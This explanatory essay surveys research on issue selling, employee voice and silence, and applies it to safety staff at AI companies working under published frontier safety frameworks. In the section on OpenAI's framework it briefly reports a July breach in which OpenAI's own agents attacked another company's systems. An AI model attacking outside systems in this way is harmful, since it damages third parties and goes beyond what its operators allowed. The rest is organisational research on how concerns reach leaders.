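# Issue Selling and Employee Voice: How Staff Get Leaders to Act on Safety Concerns

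## What issue selling, employee voice and safety frameworks are

In most organisations, the people who first notice a danger cannot stop the work themselves. A nurse might see a wrong dose on a chart, or a researcher at an AI company might see a model do something unexpected in a test. Both know the details better than the executive who could change the procedure or hold back the release, but that executive has little attention to spare because many other people are raising other issues.

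Management researchers have studied this gap for decades, mostly as issue selling and employee voice. Issue selling is what people below the top do to influence which issues senior leaders pay attention to and how they understand them. Employee voice is choosing to speak up informally to someone who could act, in the hope of improving things. A dozen AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. A safety researcher with a concern can therefore sometimes point to a promise that leaders have already made in public.

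### Issue selling

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, two organisational scholars, gave issue selling its standard definition in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993): behaviour meant to affect others' attention to an issue and their understanding of it. A vice-president may know that a model scored high on a hacking test but think the score is a quirk of the grading. The seller then still has to change the vice-president's mind about what the score means. Much of that work is framing, which means choosing the terms in which to present a concern, such as cost, duty or a promise already made.

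Dutton and Ashford start from the premise that no issue is important in itself. An organisation faces more events, trends and complaints than its top managers can take up, so which ones count as strategic depends partly on who argues for them and how well. Applied to safety, the premise is about how the organisation responds. A model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether or not the chief executive has heard of it, but someone usually has to make the case before the organisation meets about it or decides to delay.

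The 1993 paper presents a theoretical model of the choices a seller faces, but no data of its own on which choices succeed. Its sellers are middle managers, who have some standing and some access to top leaders, which many safety researchers lack.

### Voice, silence and leaving

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave.

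Hirschman's concept of voice included public protest, but organisational researchers have since narrowed it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014), a review that brought together scattered research, defines voice as informal, discretionary upward communication of ideas, concerns or problems, intended to bring improvement and directed at someone who could act. Silence is the withholding of such input. A person with nothing to say is not silent in this sense, so an outsider cannot tell from a quiet meeting whether anyone is withholding something.

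Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), a sequel covering 158 papers from leading journals, deliberately defines voice narrowly. It excludes talk among peers and external whistleblowing. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, often a regulator or a journalist. Voice and whistleblowing overlap awkwardly when an employee reports wrongdoing through a formal channel, a route with a named recipient and a procedure set up by the company or the law. Such reports are upward communication but hardly informal, and voice studies mostly ignore them.

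Suppose a researcher learns that her team has skipped a test the company promised to run before a release. If she tells her manager that the release should wait, she is using prohibitive voice, which means pointing out a harm or asking for something to stop. If she proposes a quicker version of the test for next time, she is using promotive voice, which means suggesting an improvement. If she works out which executive can delay the release and how to present the problem to them, she is selling an issue. She might also write to a regulator, resign, or say nothing.

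Promotive and prohibitive voice have different causes and effects. Morrison's later review reports that prohibitive voice raises the speaker's anxiety, while promotive voice raises pride. Her earlier review notes that psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, is more closely tied to prohibitive voice than to promotive voice. Most safety concerns are prohibitive, at least at first, because somebody has to say that something is wrong.

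Researchers long treated silence as the opposite of voice, but a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) contradicted that assumption. Whether people spoke up depended most on whether they thought they could have an impact, while whether they held back what they knew or thought depended most on psychological safety. The opposite of perceived impact is futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. These findings suggest that a company could make its staff feel safe, and so less inclined to hide what they know, without giving them much reason to think speaking up is worthwhile.

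Issue selling and voice are closely related behaviours, and the literatures on them differ mainly in whose behaviour is studied and when. Issue-selling researchers study how managers who already want to promote a strategic issue go about it. Voice researchers study whether employees at any level will speak up at all. They also measure the leader's response as "voice endorsement", which means supporting the message, agreeing with it or passing it on. Both literatures apply to a safety researcher, who has an ordinary employee's worry about speaking up but wants a strategic decision, such as a delayed launch.

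Morrison's later review identifies ethical voice as the largest gap in voice research. Researchers have tended to equate "prosocial" with "good for the organisation", and the standard questionnaires have no items on raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. Scholars of industrial relations call the whole literature managerial because it covers only the voice that management finds useful and largely ignores unions and other collective bodies. Morrison partly concedes the point. A finding about staff who suggest better workflows may also apply to staff who say that the company is breaking its word, but this has to be argued, and sometimes it will not be true.

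### What a safety framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the twelve frameworks that AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks have the same parts. The company names the catastrophes it worries about, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. It describes a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a model could make that catastrophe much more likely, and tests its models to see how close they are. It lists safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy), filters on what users can get out of it, or a pause until the protections are ready. It also sets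 rules on who decides. A framework obligation is a single promise in one of these documents to run a test, add a safeguard or hold back a release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced, for example, that the company's newest flagship model, Astra, had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

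Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the law has started to rely on them. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

One reason is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, reached 34%, and the median was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. For serious steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. An employee at such a company cannot learn from the framework whom she needs to convince. The scores measure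 what companies wrote down, not what they do, and Anthropic's score predates a complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

### Which promises are precise

The current text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July. It was still the company's policy in mid-November, as far as Zinner (2026) could tell in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article credited to him and a bot. It is the fifth edition since February, so anyone quoting a clause should check its date first.

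The main purpose of the rewrite was to separate promises from hopes. The 2024 edition still included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. The targets in its published safety roadmap "are not hard commitments" either. The remaining obligations often combine a firm number with a looser condition in the same clause.

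| Obligation in Anthropic's policy | What the text fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report on its models | Every 3 to 6 months | Whether the assessment is adequate, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Analyse a riskier model in internal use | Within 30 days | Whether the model's risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed |
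| Show the unredacted report to staff | At least 200 employees | Which employees |
| Obtain outside review of a report | At least one reviewer, who receives the report within a week of the board | Whether a model is "highly capable" and the public version "significantly redacted" |
| Delay development when ahead of competitors | Nothing | Whether there is a "strong argument" that risk is contained, and whether the lead is still significant |

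The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, normally hear of a decision after the two officers have made it. Their approval is required only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. Outside the listed scenarios, the company promises only to "strongly consider pausing".

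The 30-day rule shows how the columns interact. The deadline is precise, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model is riskier than its predecessors. A researcher who thinks this determination is overdue cannot point to a missed deadline. She first has to persuade someone that the model is riskier.

A precise rule makes even a small breach clear. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its policy's change log that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). In the new edition of the policy, it loosened the rule, perhaps with good reason, by extending the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

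It is harder to say which text is in force at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's own agents attacked another company's systems. Clauses from the older edition may not survive. OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is not the framework itself but describes current practice, and it also mixes firm commitments with looser ones. OpenAI evaluates models and safeguards at three stages (research, use by its own staff, release to outsiders), "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". But the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which leaves open whether the panel sees every decision or only some.

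Applying a numerical threshold can still require judgement. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated when the company will "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

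Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models", in a stock-market filing that Zinner quotes. A day before the filing, it had assessed its newest released model as not meeting the threshold. Anthropic must obtain outside review of its reports on any model it concludes has met the threshold, but it is not obvious which model that now is. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

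## Why employees stay silent about risks

A safety framework may contain a promise that a worried employee can cite, but she still has to decide to cite it. She has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether it is her business to say so, whether speaking will do any good, and how it might harm her. People do not always take these steps in order, or even consciously, but any step can lead them to stay silent, and a remedy that helps at one step may do nothing at another.

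### Noticing a problem and making it one's business

Employees can only raise problems they can see. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a safety framework know far more than anyone else about whether the company is keeping to it. Senior managers, the board and staff on other projects know less. A researcher who runs the tests will know that her team cut one short, while a colleague on the product side may be unable to find out. Even the researcher may be unsure what she has seen when a promise depends on a judgement, such as whether a new model is riskier than the last one.

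Employees who notice a problem do not always see it as theirs to raise. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking MBA classes and asked about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them. Thirty-four recalled at least one, on an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable taking problems to their bosses. About another quarter would speak only to certain people or about certain things, and most of this group would raise problems with their own tasks and projects but not with how the organisation was run.

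Safety obligations often fall into the area these people avoided. An engineer may feel entitled to report a bug in a test but not to question the launch that was supposed to depend on it. About a third of the interviewees also said they stayed silent because of their position, such as being new or junior. This suggests that some people see a problem clearly but assume that someone more senior should raise it.

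Employees may be less likely to report a problem when their coworkers also know about it, because each feels less responsible for reporting it and can assume that the manager has already heard. Insiya Hussain and colleagues named this the voice bystander effect in a 2019 paper, by analogy with the way people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present.

Milliken and colleagues found something similar. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it. They also cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, where a vice-president testified to "widespread knowledge of the company's shaky finances" and a culture of intimidation. But the interviews do not show that people were waiting for each other to speak. One woman at a consulting firm said that everybody knew of a problem and many people quit,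 because they did not think speaking up would make a difference. Others had watched a colleague suffer for raising an issue. If diffused responsibility is the cause, it may be enough for one person to ask whether anybody has told the boss, but that would not help much in an office where everyone has learned that telling the boss is pointless or dangerous.

### Weighing the good it will do against the cost

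An employee who decides that a problem is hers to raise still has to judge whether speaking up will change anything and whether it will hurt her. These two judgements are central to Morrison's 2014 review. People speak up more as they become more confident that it will be effective and safe. Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weights each possible outcome by how likely it seems. Suppose a researcher thinks her objection has a one-in-fifty chance of delaying a launch but is almost certain to lead to an awkward meeting with her manager. She may care far more about the delay, yet give the meeting more weight because it is so much more likely. People can therefore keep quiet about a problem they consider serious.

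The 40 interviewees' reasons for staying silent show what they expected to lose. Most gave more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason for not speaking up | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
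| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people mentioned being labeled or damaging relationships than punishment. Milliken and colleagues speculate that coworkers trust a known troublemaker less, stop including her in discussions, and are slower to help her. Her work would then suffer, damaging her credibility further, and coworkers would take even her ordinary questions in meetings as attacks. This would explain why even people with secure jobs hold back. It would also be a particular worry for safety staff, who often depend on other teams for access, data and time.

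Speaking up may be less risky on average than employees fear. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* reports that speaking up generally goes with better career outcomes, though in some circumstances it lowers a person's social standing or performance ratings. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people more readily recall information that confirms their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. These findings are weak grounds for reassuring employees, because people who speak up have often judged it safe to do so, and their careers are little evidence of what would have happened to those who judged it unsafe.

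People are also more reluctant to deliver bad news than good news, whatever the likely penalty. Psychologists call this the mum effect, and it seems to be stronger when the listener is the speaker's boss. In older studies that Milliken and colleagues review, subordinates tended to filter what they told their superiors, especially when they were keen on promotion or did not trust the boss, although the evidence is inconsistent. One result is that senior managers hear a rosier account of the organisation than the people below them would give each other.

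The 40 interviewees were fairly young, came from classes at one university, and were recalling events from memory. Milliken and colleagues suspect that this sample, if anything, understated the problem, since MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up. Their percentages are best read as a rough ranking of common motives, which another sample might easily change.

### Unspoken rules about authority

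Employees often stay silent without weighing the consequences. Morrison argued in the same review that fear can cut deliberation short, and that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about the danger of challenging authority, which affect them even when their manager is approachable. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined these beliefs in *Implicit Voice Theories* through four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. They found that staff were reluctant to make even suggestions that would clearly help the company.

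According to a summary of the research by Larsen, in *In the Presence of Power*, Detert drew on interviews with 190 working adults and found five beliefs that kept recurring:

- The boss devised the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- It is only safe to speak with solid data, or with a proposal that solves the whole problem.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors is insubordinate.
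- Raising it in front of people from outside the group embarrasses the boss, who has had no time to prepare an answer.
- Speaking up will damage one's career.

People form these beliefs over years of dealing with parents, teachers and coaches, then bring them to work. In Larsen's account, speaking up feels uncomfortable and the moment passes, usually without the employee making a decision.

Detert and Edmondson then wrote survey questions for each belief and found that the answers explained workplace silence beyond what other predictors explained. Knoll, Neves and colleagues later surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Members of the same team or organisation tended to hold similar beliefs. These shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for staying silent, even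 after the researchers allowed for how open the manager seemed and how welcoming the organisation was. They also partly accounted for the link between a manager's openness and silence. This similarity suggests that employees probably learn some of these beliefs at work and that a company could in principle change them, though the data could not show how the beliefs develop over time.

Knoll and colleagues explain that these beliefs are "implicit" because employees don't notice how much the beliefs influence them. Employees can usually state the beliefs if asked. An employee who says she had nothing worth raising may therefore be sincere and still have held something back.

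It is less clear how well these beliefs predict who will actually speak up. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, a dissertation based on 1,032 employees of an investment firm, compared employees' beliefs with supervisors' reports of how often those employees spoke up. Only two of the tests using these reports gave significant results, one of them for the belief that employees should not embarrass the boss in public.

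At an AI company, the belief that employees need solid data before speaking up could do the most harm, because evidence about a model's dangers is often disputed. Even specialists at Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had doubled the pace of research, and an employee who waited for proof would have kept quiet while the question was open. The rule against embarrassing the boss could also matter, since saying that the company has broken its framework often means saying that a particular executive approved something he should not have. Both points extrapolate from findings in other workplaces, and people at AI companies may have learned different habits.

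### How far an open leader helps

Managers can reduce some of this silence. In a 2007 study of a restaurant chain, Detert and Ethan Burris found that employees spoke up more to managers they saw as open to their ideas, largely because these managers made speaking up seem less risky. Openness predicted speaking up more consistently than inspiring leadership did.

A supervisor's openness to input seems to matter most to employees who feel they have little power. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. They found that feeling powerless leads people to withhold what they know, as NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports. The effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. The experiment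 makes the causal claim more credible, because surveys alone would not show whether feeling powerless causes silence or results from it.

Even employees with an open supervisor pay attention to leaders higher up. Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed 89 employees at a large technology company, in units chosen because their staff scored high or low on a company survey about speaking up. When people explained why they did or did not speak up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*. Some of their beliefs about these leaders came from stories passed around the company. A safety researcher might therefore trust her own manager and still keep quiet because of what she has heard about a vice-president she has never met.

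Morrison's 2022 review reports that employees speak up more as their relationship with their manager improves, but less once the two become very close. It also describes employees who used formal channels such as suggestion boxes for helpful ideas while becoming more careful about anything that might disturb harmony. Morrison found so many partial and inconsistent results on leadership that she called it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

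### Why safety and impact need separate remedies

An open manager might help employees speak up by making it seem less dangerous or more likely to work. Sherf and colleagues separated these two explanations in their study of voice and silence, and Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* describes how they did it.

Sherf and colleagues started from a theory in personality research that people have two largely independent motivational systems. The approach system drives people towards things they want, with feelings such as hope and enthusiasm. The avoidance system makes them alert to threats and inclined to avoid them. The researchers reasoned that voice belongs to the approach system, because people speak up to bring about something better, and that silence belongs to the avoidance system, because people hold back to protect themselves. This holds even for prohibitive voice,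 because a person who warns of harm takes a risk to achieve something for the group.

If the theory is right, perceived impact should matter more for voice and psychological safety more for silence. The researchers first tested this in a meta-analysis of 162 papers. Over 50,000 people had answered questions about voice but only about 12,500 about silence, and the researchers thought the field should correct this imbalance.

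The correlation between voice and silence, corrected for measurement error, was only −0.15, where −1 would make them perfect opposites. How often someone speaks up therefore accounts for only about 2% of the differences in how much people hold back. Sherf and colleagues also found that, of the variation in voice that could be predicted, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%.

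These percentages divide up only the part of voice or silence that the predictors explain, which may be a modest part of the whole. They show which cause matters more for each behaviour, but not how much more staff would speak up if a company doubled their sense of impact.

Studies that measure everything at one moment also cannot show what causes what. Speaking up might lead people to believe they have influence, rather than the other way round. The second study therefore questioned the same people at regular intervals for six months. The pattern from the meta-analysis held both when comparing different people and from month to month. How much someone spoke up or held back did not predict how much impact or safety they perceived later, which counts against the reverse explanation. The pattern also held in a further study that allowed for differences in temperament. Something that changes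 both the perceptions and the behaviour, such as a new manager, could still explain part of the result.

On any single issue, voice and silence are opposites, since a person either raises it or does not. They stop being opposites only when researchers add up behaviour across many issues or over time. An employee can offer ideas every week and still hide a safety concern that frightens her, so a manager who hears plenty from her has little reason to conclude that he has heard everything.

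Encouraging voice and reducing silence therefore require different measures. To get more voice, an organisation has to show people that their input counts. Research Square's summary of the study suggests asking for ideas directly and then explaining what became of them, including why the organisation dropped some. To reduce silence, the organisation has to make it safer to raise sensitive subjects, for instance by protecting people from a backlash and offering several routes, such as private meetings, anonymous surveys and talks with more senior leaders. If an AI company sets up an anonymous line for safety concerns but never reports what it did with them, staff may reveal some things they had been hiding, but they will have little reason to go on raising problems. If a company publishes every change it made in response to staff but lets managers treat critics coldly, it could get plenty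 of suggestions and still not hear about the most serious problems.

Staying silent also seems to contribute to burnout. Silence accounted for 92% of the variation in burnout that voice and silence together predicted. A later meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 people, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, found a moderate correlation of 0.36 between burnout and speaking up less or withholding more. This does not prove that silence causes burnout, because burned-out people may stop speaking up.

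These results may not fully apply to an employee who thinks her company is breaking a promise. The standard questionnaires leave out misconduct, as Morrison conceded, so the research offers little insight into Enron or Wells Fargo, where people knew and stayed quiet. The 67% and 28% come largely from people thinking about ordinary suggestions and problems. Accusing a superior of breaking a commitment is riskier than proposing a better workflow, and psychological safety may well matter more in that decision than it does on average. The separation of voice from silence seems more likely to carry over than the exact shares.

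### Whether fear or futility is commoner

Employees may stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, not only because they are afraid. Detert, Burris and Harrison called managers' common assumption that quiet employees are frightened a myth, based on 439 full-time workers who answered the Cornell National Social Survey. Of these, 26% had withheld problems or ideas out of a sense of futility and 20% out of fear of personal consequences, according to figures quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015). At a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Rosen (2024), in *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, also cites a meta-analysis as some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear.

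In the survey, women and men, people with more and less education, and people on high and low incomes were about equally likely to hold back for either reason. Highly paid professionals, including those on safety staff, therefore seem as likely as anyone else to stay silent.

Still, futility's lead over fear is not large. With 439 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, employees mentioned fear of being labeled and fear of damaging relationships slightly more often than futility, and fear of retaliation only slightly less often. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as fear. A survey question about "personal consequences" may make people think of dismissal or a lost promotion, when their actual worry is that a colleague will find them tiresome.

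Sherf and colleagues found that silence depends much more on psychological safety, which also seems to conflict with futility being the most common reason for withholding concerns. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of study measure different things. A survey counts how many people give a reason, while a meta-analysis identifies what distinguishes people who hold back a lot from people who hold back a little. If nearly everyone thinks some complaints are a waste of time, that belief would be common but wouldn't explain why one person holds back far more than another.

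Self-reports probably also undercount fear, though these surveys can't show by how much. It is more comfortable to say that speaking up was pointless than to admit being afraid, and the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson studied influence people partly without their noticing.

The subject also matters, because the Cornell respondents were describing routine problems and possible improvements, where the potential gain is small and an employee can easily decide not to speak up. With a grave safety risk, the possible benefit and harm from speaking up are both much greater. Futility looks like the better first guess for silence about everyday problems. For silence about a serious breach, the evidence does not favour either cause clearly enough to justify tackling only one.

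### What is known about AI staff

The most direct account of how staff at AI companies talk about risk is a New York Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. The reporters spoke to a dozen employees at several leading companies. In a group chat, one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had, in effect, "taken the group chat public". Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google were having similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

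These messages document worry that many colleagues shared before one of them made it public, but they do not show that anyone was hiding it from management. Six of the people the reporters interviewed said some employees were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Two said colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. Any silence at these companies is about specific things that individuals leave out. Employees can discuss the general danger at length in a group chat while nobody mentions a test the team skipped.

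The article also contains the clearest statement that AI staff feared seeming alarmist. It quotes Connor Leahy as saying that people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy was talking about speaking in public, and he does not work at any of these companies. He is the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation. His remark is an outsider's impression of other people's motives, but it fits what Milliken and colleagues heard about labels. It is also plausible that a researcher who values careful evidence would hate for colleagues to think her hysterical.

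Employees at AI companies may feel that speaking up is futile even though their leaders often share their concerns. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both written publicly about the dangers. According to the article, though, both companies were planning stock-market listings, feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down, and had to consider Chinese competitors. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. After hearing this, an employee could believe that her chief executive shares her concern but that raising it again will change nothing. This is a plausible reading, but the employees in the article do not describe feeling this way.

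Money and legal exposure may also keep employees silent. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms, which concerned what departing employees might say outside the company. It is an inference that current employees who own shares hesitate to raise concerns internally that could delay a launch or a listing. They do have a financial incentive to stay silent, and studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that people respond to smaller incentives.

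Legal liability could also discourage employees from stating concerns plainly in writing. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so an email saying that the company has missed a required test might later become evidence against it. An employee who realises this might raise the matter only in conversation or soften it into a question, and a cautious manager might encourage her to. This is an inference from how the law works and is not based on any employee's account.

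Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a practical obstacle to outside reviews of whether a company follows its framework, since employees may not be candid with a reviewer. They also suggest that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management, citing research from 2005, well before these companies existed. The same employee might do both in one review, protecting her team on one question and then telling the reviewer something she had been unable to say to her boss.

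## What middle managers do to win senior attention

An employee who decides to speak up still has to get a busy executive to take the problem seriously. Most research on how people do this is about middle managers, who run a team or department but need someone more senior to approve a new policy or a bigger budget.

### The choices a seller makes

Dutton and Ashford's 1993 model divides issue selling into packaging an issue and selling it. *Selling Issues with Solutions* (Alt and Craig, 2016) lists the decisions about content that packaging involves: whether to present the issue with a solution or in more abstract terms, whether to tie it to other concerns, and how to frame it. Selling covers how the seller proceeds, including whom she approaches, whom she brings with her, how formal she is and when she acts.

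Suppose the head of a testing team at an AI company thinks the next model needs another month of tests. She could ask only for the month, or make it part of a wider complaint about rushed releases. She could speak privately to the research director or raise the matter at the launch meeting, and she could do either alone or with the head of security. Each option has drawbacks. Allies bring information and support, but they will want a say in what the group asks for. A director finds it harder to ignore a concern raised in front of his colleagues, but he may feel ambushed, and many employees believe they should never embarrass the boss in public.

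A manager who sells an issue also risks her reputation. Leaders are more likely to listen to her next time if they take up her issue and it proves important, but she loses credibility if they come to see it as trivial, so she has good reason to choose her issues carefully. This is a problem for anyone who warns about unlikely disasters. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm will probably cause none, and a well-founded warning about it will then look like a false alarm.

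### What hospital managers described

In 2001, Dutton and Ashford, with O'Neill and Lawrence, added the data that the 1993 model lacked. They interviewed 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital and asked each to describe successful and failed attempts to direct top managers' attention to an issue. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, an issue could be any event, development or trend that might affect the hospital's performance. Managers talked about updating outdated practices, increasing budgets and improving the safety of staff and patients, so the study covered safety concerns but mixed them with ordinary requests.

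The interviews produced 82 accounts, nearly two per manager. The researchers sorted what the managers had done into three types of "moves":

- Packaging moves shaped the issue itself. Managers presented it with the logic of a business plan, or connected it to other issues and to goals the hospital already had.
- Involvement moves brought in other people, both peers and superiors, through formal and informal processes.
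- Process moves concerned the conduct of the attempt. Managers used formal communication channels, educated themselves about the issue before trying to sell it, and thought about timing, such as when to persist and when to bring in others.

"Moves That Matter" (Dutton, Ashford, O'Neill and Lawrence, 2001) concluded that packaging, involvement and timing all mattered, and that managers needed three kinds of knowledge about their organisation to handle them well. Relational knowledge is knowing who has a stake in an issue, who influences whom, and who is likely to object. Normative knowledge is knowing how people in the organisation expect others to behave, such as what sort of data they trust and whether a proposal belongs in a meeting or a memo. Strategic knowledge is knowing the organisation's goals and priorities well enough to connect an issue to them.

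This may be the study's most useful finding for safety staff, because none of the three is knowledge of the problem. A researcher who recently joined an AI company may understand a model's dangers better than anyone else there, yet not know that executives set release dates at a weekly meeting she does not attend. Some of the employees who told Milliken and colleagues that they felt too junior to speak up may therefore have been right that they were poorly placed to win leaders' support, although a better-placed colleague could have helped.

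The study is weaker evidence that the moves cause success. The researchers wanted to learn managers' implicit theories of issue selling, meaning their own sense of what works. A manager who says that her business case won the budget is reporting such a theory, and she may be right. But the 82 accounts concern different issues, raised by different people with different bosses, so it is hard to separate the effect of a move from the appeal of the issue. A proposal that would obviously save money is easy to write up as a business plan and would probably have won support without one.

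### How environmental staff learned to sell at a chip maker

The hospital managers described single attempts, some successful and some not. Jennifer Howard-Grenville studied one group that kept raising the same kind of issue for years. She spent nine months as a full-time intern at a large computer chip manufacturer, which she calls Chipco, in a team that was trying to reduce the environmental damage from the company's manufacturing processes. She watched project meetings, conducted several dozen interviews, and collected emails, minutes and presentations from projects that had begun before she arrived.

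Chipco's executives had already accepted that the environment mattered. In *Getting In*, an early version of her study, Howard-Grenville explains that they had seen bans and restrictions on some of the company's chemicals, and delays to new factories over permits and local objections. In 1992 they set up a senior council, which adopted policies favouring cleaner chemicals. In 1994 the company began setting environmental goals for each new generation of its manufacturing process. But the council had little direct influence on individual projects. About 1,500 process engineers, a powerful group whose work kept Chipco ahead of its competitors, made most of those decisions. EnviroTech, the environmental team, had three managers and eight engineers.

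Safety staff at an AI company with a published framework may be in a similar position. Its leaders have made a general commitment, but a group much larger and more prestigious than the safety staff makes the daily decisions that determine whether the company keeps it.

Howard-Grenville analysed seven of the 28 environmental projects she had come across, leaving out those with too little data or no outcome yet. She asked participants how each had turned out. The environmental staff and the process engineers were almost unanimous, and the environmental staff were as ready as anyone to call a project a "disaster".

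| Project | Aim | Started | Participants' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructor | Treat a new, highly toxic liquid waste | 1992 | Failure |
| Greenhouse | Use less of a class of chemicals identified as greenhouse gases | 1993 | Failure |
| Recycler | Recycle an acid used in manufacturing | 1994 | Failure |
| Decision Tool | Improve decisions about environmental projects | 1997 | Success |
| Clean Air | Reduce hazardous emissions from new equipment | 1997 | Success |
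| Blue Skies | Choose a way to reduce a non-toxic but unsightly emission | 1997 | Success |
| Capturer | Develop equipment needed for the Greenhouse project | 1997 | Failure |

In every project, people disagreed about what the environmental concern meant and whether it was legitimate, and sometimes about whether EnviroTech itself was legitimate. Howard-Grenville identified three practices that the environmental staff used in response. Framing helped them and the engineers reach a shared understanding of the problem, negotiating support established that the concern was legitimate, and mobilizing resources gave the staff some power to influence others.

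Framing was the most important practice because the other two were less effective without it. The environmental staff used it to show both how their concerns resembled what process engineers already cared about and how they differed. Someone proposing to recycle an acid, for example, might first discuss purity, which every chip engineer worries about, and then explain why recycling raises questions that the usual purity tests do not cover. The engineers might treat the proposal as routine and miss what was new about it if she mentioned only the resemblance, or decide it was none of their business if she mentioned only the difference.

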